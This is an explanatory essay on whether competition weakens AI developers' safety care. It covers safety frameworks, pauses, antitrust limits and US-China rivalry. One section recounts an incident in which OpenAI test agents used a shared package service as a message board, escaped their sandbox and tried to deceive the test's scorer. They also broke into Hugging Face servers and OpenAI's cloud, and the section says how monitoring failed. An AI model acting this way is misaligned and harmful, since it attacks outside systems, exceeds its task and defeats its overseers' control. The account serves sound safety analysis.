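On September 29, 2026, the New York Times described internal emails that give better evidence of how executives weighed speed against care. Months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, two employees told top executives they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed, according to Business Standard's reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

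In this case, staff raised a safety problem and executives gave the schedule as their reason for continuing. Whether OpenAI "considered the step necessary" depends on whose judgement counts as the company's. The two employees thought more monitoring was needed, but the decision-makers either disagreed or did not think it worth a delay.

The link to competition is an inference. The executives' reported answer concerned a release date, and a company with no rivals might also insist on a date, to please investors or keep a promise to customers. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of the security company Abundant Security, did connect OpenAI's security to competition. He told the Times that it was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very quickly and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own infrastructure. This is an outside expert's opinion of the company,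 not a first-hand account of the decision. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously but recognises that it must improve faster, according to Yang Liang's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times report.

People inside the industry say they feel competitive pressure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. These people are well informed, but they are not disinterested. Employees may find it easier to blame competition than their own managers, and Amodei runs one of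 OpenAI's main rivals. Their statements also concern the speed of the whole field and do not identify a test that anyone skipped.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a test. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that block hacking in its commercial products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

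Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26.

The trouble began during training, two months before the attack. On May 8 an agent received a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required files from the internet and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get access through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network from which agents fetched software packages. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board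 and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, and the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept going until their traffic knocked out the service on July 4. Investigators discovered the break-in only after the outage, then took the compromised system offline and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

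A new message board appeared a day later. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many of the agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that ExploitGym had 198 such tasks, or 22% of the total, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that serve as proof of a completed task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without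 attacking anyone.

The agents reached the internet through another unknown flaw in Artifactory and found Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already exposed online. They used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used somebody's account at another service to store material. Agents joined in even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

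Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data were affected. On July 19, agents broke further into OpenAI's systems, gaining administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and the ability to read 956 stored secrets, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. This set off another alarm, and on July 20 investigators realized that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public the next day.

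### What had failed, and what OpenAI changed

Several protections failed together. Agents that were meant to be isolated all used the same service, so they could see traces of one another's work. Any agent that found a new flaw in that service could also use it to reach the internet. Staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but nobody had connected them.

Training had made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that the research model had earned rewards for cheating and for breaking into parts of its environment unrelated to the task. This kind of probing became more frequent over one training run. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which the model faced impossible tasks, seldom gave up, and received messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal.

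OpenAI already had tools that would have helped. In its later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A separate system that reviews agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had a good reason to leave off safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement. But that reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff, which need not affect the score.

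After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its agents' environment, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now requires high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It also began expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, regularly attacking its own defences with automated tools, and building a way to halt a test across the whole company. It centralised more of the responsibility for handling incidents. Some of these measures were unfinished when the company described them in August.

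### Was haste a cause?

METR's investigation could not determine whether OpenAI cut corners because of competition, since it examined the agents' behavior rather than managers' decisions. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, and METR spent nearly all its effort on the final week of that period. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, the later break-in at OpenAI and the company's own response. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company might have limited an independent audit.

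METR's own account is more favourable. OpenAI invited its investigators back twice after their first visit and gave them broader data when they pointed out gaps. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting its report, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from bringing in outsiders, but it stands by its conclusions.

Some of the timeline suggests that the company was rushing. Staff let a test continue after an alarm, and the company restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a central service. The two employees had complained about monitoring during tests, which is one of the things that failed. If executives turned down improvements to keep to a release date, the schedule may well have contributed to what followed.

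But it is unclear from the published accounts of the emails whether the employees wanted anything that would have caught these agents. Each of the known mistakes also has an innocent explanation, and a developer with no competitors could have made the same ones. The staff on call faced a situation that nobody had seen before. Even the company that makes Artifactory had not known about its decisive flaws. The leaders who might have stopped the tests did not know what the message board was.

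Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Amodei describes the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Commercial pressure could explain why so many rivals failed in the same way within a few months, but so could a sudden improvement in their models, which became good enough to break out of environments built for weaker ones. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these companies with a frontier developer that faces no competition, and there isn't one.

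### Evidence from races in science

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein make a comparison of this kind in biology, among researchers who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer improving its work risks another team publishing first. Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of how precise the data are and how well the structure fits them. Hill and Stein could use these measures to compare the quality of many projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

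Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew the most competing teams, which finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, large projects whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. In these groups, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker, which suggests that the race was a cause. They estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

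This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything available about AI companies, but it concerns a different activity. The biologists cut corners on the quality of their protein structures, which other scientists could inspect and on which their reputations partly depended. Precautions during the training of an AI model are harder for outsiders to see, so competition might erode them more. Yet AI companies could also lose customers or be sued, and a serious accident could harm them far more than a poor structure harms a biologist. The damage from a catastrophe would also be irreversible, unlike a poor protein structure, which a later team can redo. The result makes it more plausible that competition reduces care in AI, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

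Someone with access to company records could do a similar study of AI developers by checking whether each one spends less time testing its models when a rival is about to release something. A consistent pattern would be far more convincing evidence than another leaked email.

### Companies under the same pressure behave differently

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that companies in the same market take different amounts of care, which would mean that competition alone doesn't determine how careful they are. A panel of experts graded nine companies in July on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades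 for sharing information ranged from B+ to D−, so the companies make different choices about what to disclose. On existential safety, which concerns the most extreme dangers, no company did better than D+ and six received an F.

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and a company can earn credit in its index by publishing policies it later fails to follow. OpenAI's second place is hard to reconcile with the events of that same month. Still, competition alone would not explain the changes in the rankings. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both were competing in the same market.

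A low rank can also result from competition, if developers that fall behind take more risks, as players tended to in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Mistral, which came last in the index, trails the leading companies and has far less money to spend on safety staff. This explanation works less well for xAI, which is closer to the front. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that the leading companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

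## Can AI companies hold back without government rules?

Leading AI companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Most of those pledges were part of the companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on the tests and safeguards a company requires as its models grow more capable. Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Even so, legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

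### How a safety framework works

A framework is mostly a list of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous ability, the level at which that ability becomes a serious threat, and the safeguards the company must have before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

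Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. For AI research, one sign of a Critical model is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

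Automated tests screen each model that the policy covers. Staff send the results to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's revenue, decide whether to delay a model, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

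### What happens if a rival is less careful

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

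The clause makes some sense for misuse, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if anyone can already get help with a weapon from an unguarded one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer losing control of its own agents, since one company's escaped agents don't make another's any less dangerous.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak limit. If every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own. The main protection against this is the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even if it never invokes the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

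This clause was still in force well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company had expected to update the policy before any of its models became Critical. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 edition of the policy.

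### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, contained a stronger promise that did not depend on what anyone else did. If the company's models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

Anthropic removed this promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced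 this situation, but it gave up the promise because it expected to.

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument, which outsiders can check, that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic does promise to publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

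A few of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but they depend on its competitors. These promises apply to models that can fully replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
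| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover the situation that careful developers worry about most, when several companies are close together in AI development and one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to.

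A conditional promise is a reasonable strategy in an assurance game, where each developer wants to be careful if its rivals are. But it works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic warns that it often won't know which situation it is in.

The change angered people who had trusted the old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such commitments from any AI company were worthless. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure can do harm, because governments may rely on it and delay writing laws. But the old promise was valuable because it was unconditional. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a commitment to caution slows rivals only if it is credible, and it is hard to make a commitment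 credible through a policy that the company's own board can amend. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, although some of the changes strengthened outside review.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company can do more good by competing than by staying out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". If Anthropic publishes safety techniques and detailed accounts of its risks, other companies can use the techniques and the public can oversee AI better. If its good practices attract staff and customers, competitors have a commercial reason to copy them.

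Amodei describes how this works in recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, so this could be a strong incentive, but Amodei heads the company that benefits and doesn't name the practices or the other companies.

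There is some independent evidence that AI companies copy one another's safety practices. In October 2024 Anthropic began writing separate reports on what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI adopted similar reports six months later. In its own framework, it noted the parallel with Anthropic and credited Meta with influencing how it chooses which dangers to track. But a developer can copy these reports without delaying its next model, so this example does not show that companies would copy a costly delay.

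Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to get its competitors to raise their standards, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. By competing so hard, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, the harm from the faster race outweighs the benefit. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still raise standards, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading. Mowshowitz finds the recruiting mechanism appealing but warns that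 candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may praise a practice they don't care about, and so mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

The two mainly disagree about how dangerous AI would be if careful developers built it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds the technology and how. Having a more careful company in the lead helps much less if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

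In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf argues that every proposal in Amodei's first essay on pacing would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. Karpf also argues that voluntary inspection is no substitute for bank supervision, which works because the law requires it. Karpf wrote this in September 2026. In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei asked for binding legislation and argued that complying with it should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. This would expose Anthropic to costs as well as benefits, which answers part of Karpf's objection.

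A statement published on November 18 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories think AI development is too fast and others want it faster, so the statement shows their distrust of Anthropic more than support for any particular alternative.

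### What companies have held back so far

Whatever their motives, both leading companies gave up some speed in 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model with safeguards |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks |
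| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Under two weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on capabilities | 14 days per model |

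Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model had become much better at hacking. It gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later confirmed that the model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws. The decision cost Anthropic sales and gave defenders some time. But limiting a release only affects customers and doesn't slow the developer's next training run.

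OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. When it announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The framework therefore had some effect, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of a very public accident.

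A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to fall so far behind that customers leave. This is roughly what a race to the top would look like, with the fear of losing customers limiting how far each company goes.

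OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

These pauses were all responses to something that had gone wrong, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay in November. He said the company wanted more time to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the announcement on November 30.

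### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Postponing a training run can delay a dangerous capability by much less than the length of the postponement, because only the work that depends on the run has to wait. Anthropic's researchers can use the extra weeks to improve their methods with existing models, and the run may then benefit from those improvements. Other companies continue at their normal speed, and if one of them would have reached the capability first anyway, a delay at Anthropic does not change the date.

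The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new frontier model. Anthropic may not use such a model to improve the capabilities of future models until two weeks after training it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because it builds up over several generations of models, but it stays small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

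These figures depend on a forecasting model of a process nobody has observed from start to finish, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence, but simple arithmetic gives a similar picture. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude are needed once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all useful work stopped during each one. In the first essay on pacing, Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

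Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step, and proposes 60 to 90 days for legislation, which would bind competitors too. A company's willingness to wait longer when its competitors must also wait is close to what the race models predict.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If each company would slow down more when its rivals did too, the companies could try to agree on a slowdown among themselves. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Obstacles include distrust and American competition law, known as antitrust law.

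Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may pause alone for any reason, but it takes a legal risk if it pauses because a competitor has agreed to do the same. A court can infer an agreement from private conversations followed by matching behaviour, even without a signed contract. Even a public offer can be risky, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies for openly inviting competitors to collude.

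Courts normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal in themselves, without considering whether they had good effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Agreements to share safety research or design a common test would usually fall under this more forgiving rule. An agreement to hold back new products for three months, or not to train models above a certain size, is much riskier. It looks more like a limit on output, because customers would get weaker products than competition would have given them.

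Even under the rule of reason, the developers' main argument might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be defending their agreement with almost the same argument.

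The penalties include fines of $100 million or more for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Anyone the agreement harmed can also sue for three times their losses, so informal approval from the current administration would not fully protect the companies.

Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled the case by agreeing to stop. A joint slowdown in AI might protect the public, but it would also save the leading companies a lot of money on computing and let them keep selling their existing models without worrying that a rival would release a better one.

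Developers can lawfully ask the government to restrain them all. The employees' petition about competitive pressure asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan reports that Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". An agreement between companies would probably need an antitrust exemption to be lawful. The exemption would have to cover limits on training and the exchange of information needed to check them, while antitrust law continued to apply to prices, wages and customers.

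The Defense Production Act already allows the government to sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under it. The Justice Department can also state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but that doesn't prevent private lawsuits. To keep companies from using an exemption to form a cartel, officials would need to approve the terms and supervise the companies. Even a voluntary agreement to slow down would therefore need the government's help.

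### How far voluntary restraint can go

Companies can act much faster than legislators. OpenAI rebuilt much of its research security within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Early voluntary measures could also help regulators decide whether to require the same of every company. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

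Modest restraint may not hurt a company commercially. AI shares fell when leading developers called for a slowdown in September, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its training delay and 14-day wait, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Investors may have seen better security as good for the business, or may have thought such short delays would make little difference.

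Longer delays are much harder, because a developer that pauses alone uses up its short lead over its competitors. A six-week pause uses up almost half of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model, and the closest competitors with closed models are even less far behind. A careful company can pause alone if making advanced AI safe takes a few more weeks of engineering, but not if it takes years, as Lifland and colleagues believe.

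Voluntary restraint also doesn't bind developers that don't want it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". OpenAI similarly calls for shared limits on how far AI should outstrip people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and warns that a company holding back alone can lose ground. An antitrust exemption would let the American companies that share this view make an agreement, but that agreement would not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other developer in China.

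## How does rivalry between countries change the case?

Unlike an agreement between companies, a US law could bind American developers that would rather race, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Governments therefore face a problem similar to the companies', because each may go without rules that it would want if every other country had them.

Governments compete over AI for two reasons. Some want their own developers to win because they expect AI to bring military and economic power. Others keep their rules lighter than their neighbours' to attract investment. Shared rules largely remove the fear of losing companies to a laxer neighbour. They help less when a government expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else, because that government must also trust a military rival to obey the rules.

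### Governments that want their own companies to win

When executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) describes the fear behind such remarks, which is that American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage in AI. The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says that the Biden administration and both Trump administrations treated China as America's most important competitor in AI.

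Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He had repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that rivalry affects policy, although a president who dislikes regulation for other reasons might also use China to justify opposing it.

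The same rivalry has produced some strict rules. American export controls stop companies from selling their best chips to China, even though this costs them sales. A government under this pressure readily regulates what might help its rival but hesitates to adopt rules that might slow its own developers.

### Governments that want to attract or keep companies

Companies sometimes threaten to leave over regulation. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the text, but it was also trying to make Europe more competitive. In the same week, US Vice President JD Vance warned a summit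 in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

The evidence from California is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of very large models in September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, and Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in San Francisco.

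Governments worry about driving companies away, but there is little sign that companies would leave. A big market gives its government a lot of power over companies that want to sell there. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the European Union, wherever it trained the model, so a company that moved its head office to London would still have to comply if it offered its models in the EU.

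This works less well for rules on training. A duty that depends on sales does not cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research. If the duty depends instead on where training happens, developers have a reason to build their next data centre in another country. A government can close both gaps by applying the duty to every company based in its territory, wherever the computers are, but a company can then escape the duty by moving to another country.

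### The argument that China will win

Opponents of American rules on training often argue as follows:

1. The rules would slow American developers noticeably.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down in response.
3. The American lead is so small that the delay could lose it.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the accidents that the rules would prevent.

Each of these claims is a matter of degree, and an invented example shows how they combine. Suppose an American company has a 90% chance of building a decisive AI system before a Chinese one does. Whoever builds it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both countries. American rules would reduce that risk to 5% for the American company, but would also reduce its chance of building the system first to 80%.

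| | Catastrophe | Safe Chinese win | Safe American win |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| American rules only | 6% | 18% | 76% |
| Both countries adopt the rules, and the odds of winning stay at 90% | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |

If the United States adopts the rules alone, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of a safe Chinese win by 9. The rules are then worth having if the United States considers a safe Chinese win less than 44% as bad as a catastrophe (4 ÷ 9). If China adopts the rules too, the United States would do better without them only if it considered a Chinese win ten times as bad as a catastrophe.

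The answer depends heavily on how much the rules would reduce the American chance of winning. If the reduction were only one percentage point, acting alone would be worthwhile unless a Chinese win was almost five times as bad as a catastrophe. The answer depends just as heavily on the risk of catastrophe. If the risks were 1% and 0.5% instead of 10% and 5%, the 44% threshold would fall to about 4%. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about the rules because one of them thinks a catastrophe is much more likely.

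### How much would rules slow American developers?

Most existing laws require no more than writing safety documents and reporting incidents, which occupies a few staff and delays training very little. But Gould and Bostock expect compulsory 60-day waits to cause a 126-day delay, which is longer than the 93-day gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and closed models. Opponents of rules can therefore make a serious case against a long wait that applies only to American companies.

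Security rules may even protect a country's lead by making it harder for a rival to steal a model's weights. Accidents also slow development. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026 after its agents got out of control, and a rule that had prevented either incident might have saved the company about as much time as it took to follow.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

China already regulates AI, in some respects more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, developers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. But these rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public. They can delay a release but barely affect research inside the company, where a race to build more powerful models takes place.

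Chinese officials have also begun to discuss those dangers. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a government safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Enforcing a slowdown would be a large job, however, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models by a count Thorbecke cites, although only a few developers there are near the frontier.

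It matters whether China is racing towards superintelligence. The introduction to an essay by the scholar Di Dongsheng (Di, *China's AI Strategy*) describes the leadership as favouring the practical use of AI in particular industries while Americans bet on superintelligence. If that is right, the United States is partly racing against itself. But Chinese companies have been showing more interest in superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba publicly embraced it as a goal in 2025, which challenged the picture of a purely practical China. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet the prospect of something far beyond it.

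In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS", but the evidence does not justify that much confidence. Beijing did reject a slowdown in September 2026, in response to an essay in which Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an offer that applied equally to both sides, which nobody has made.

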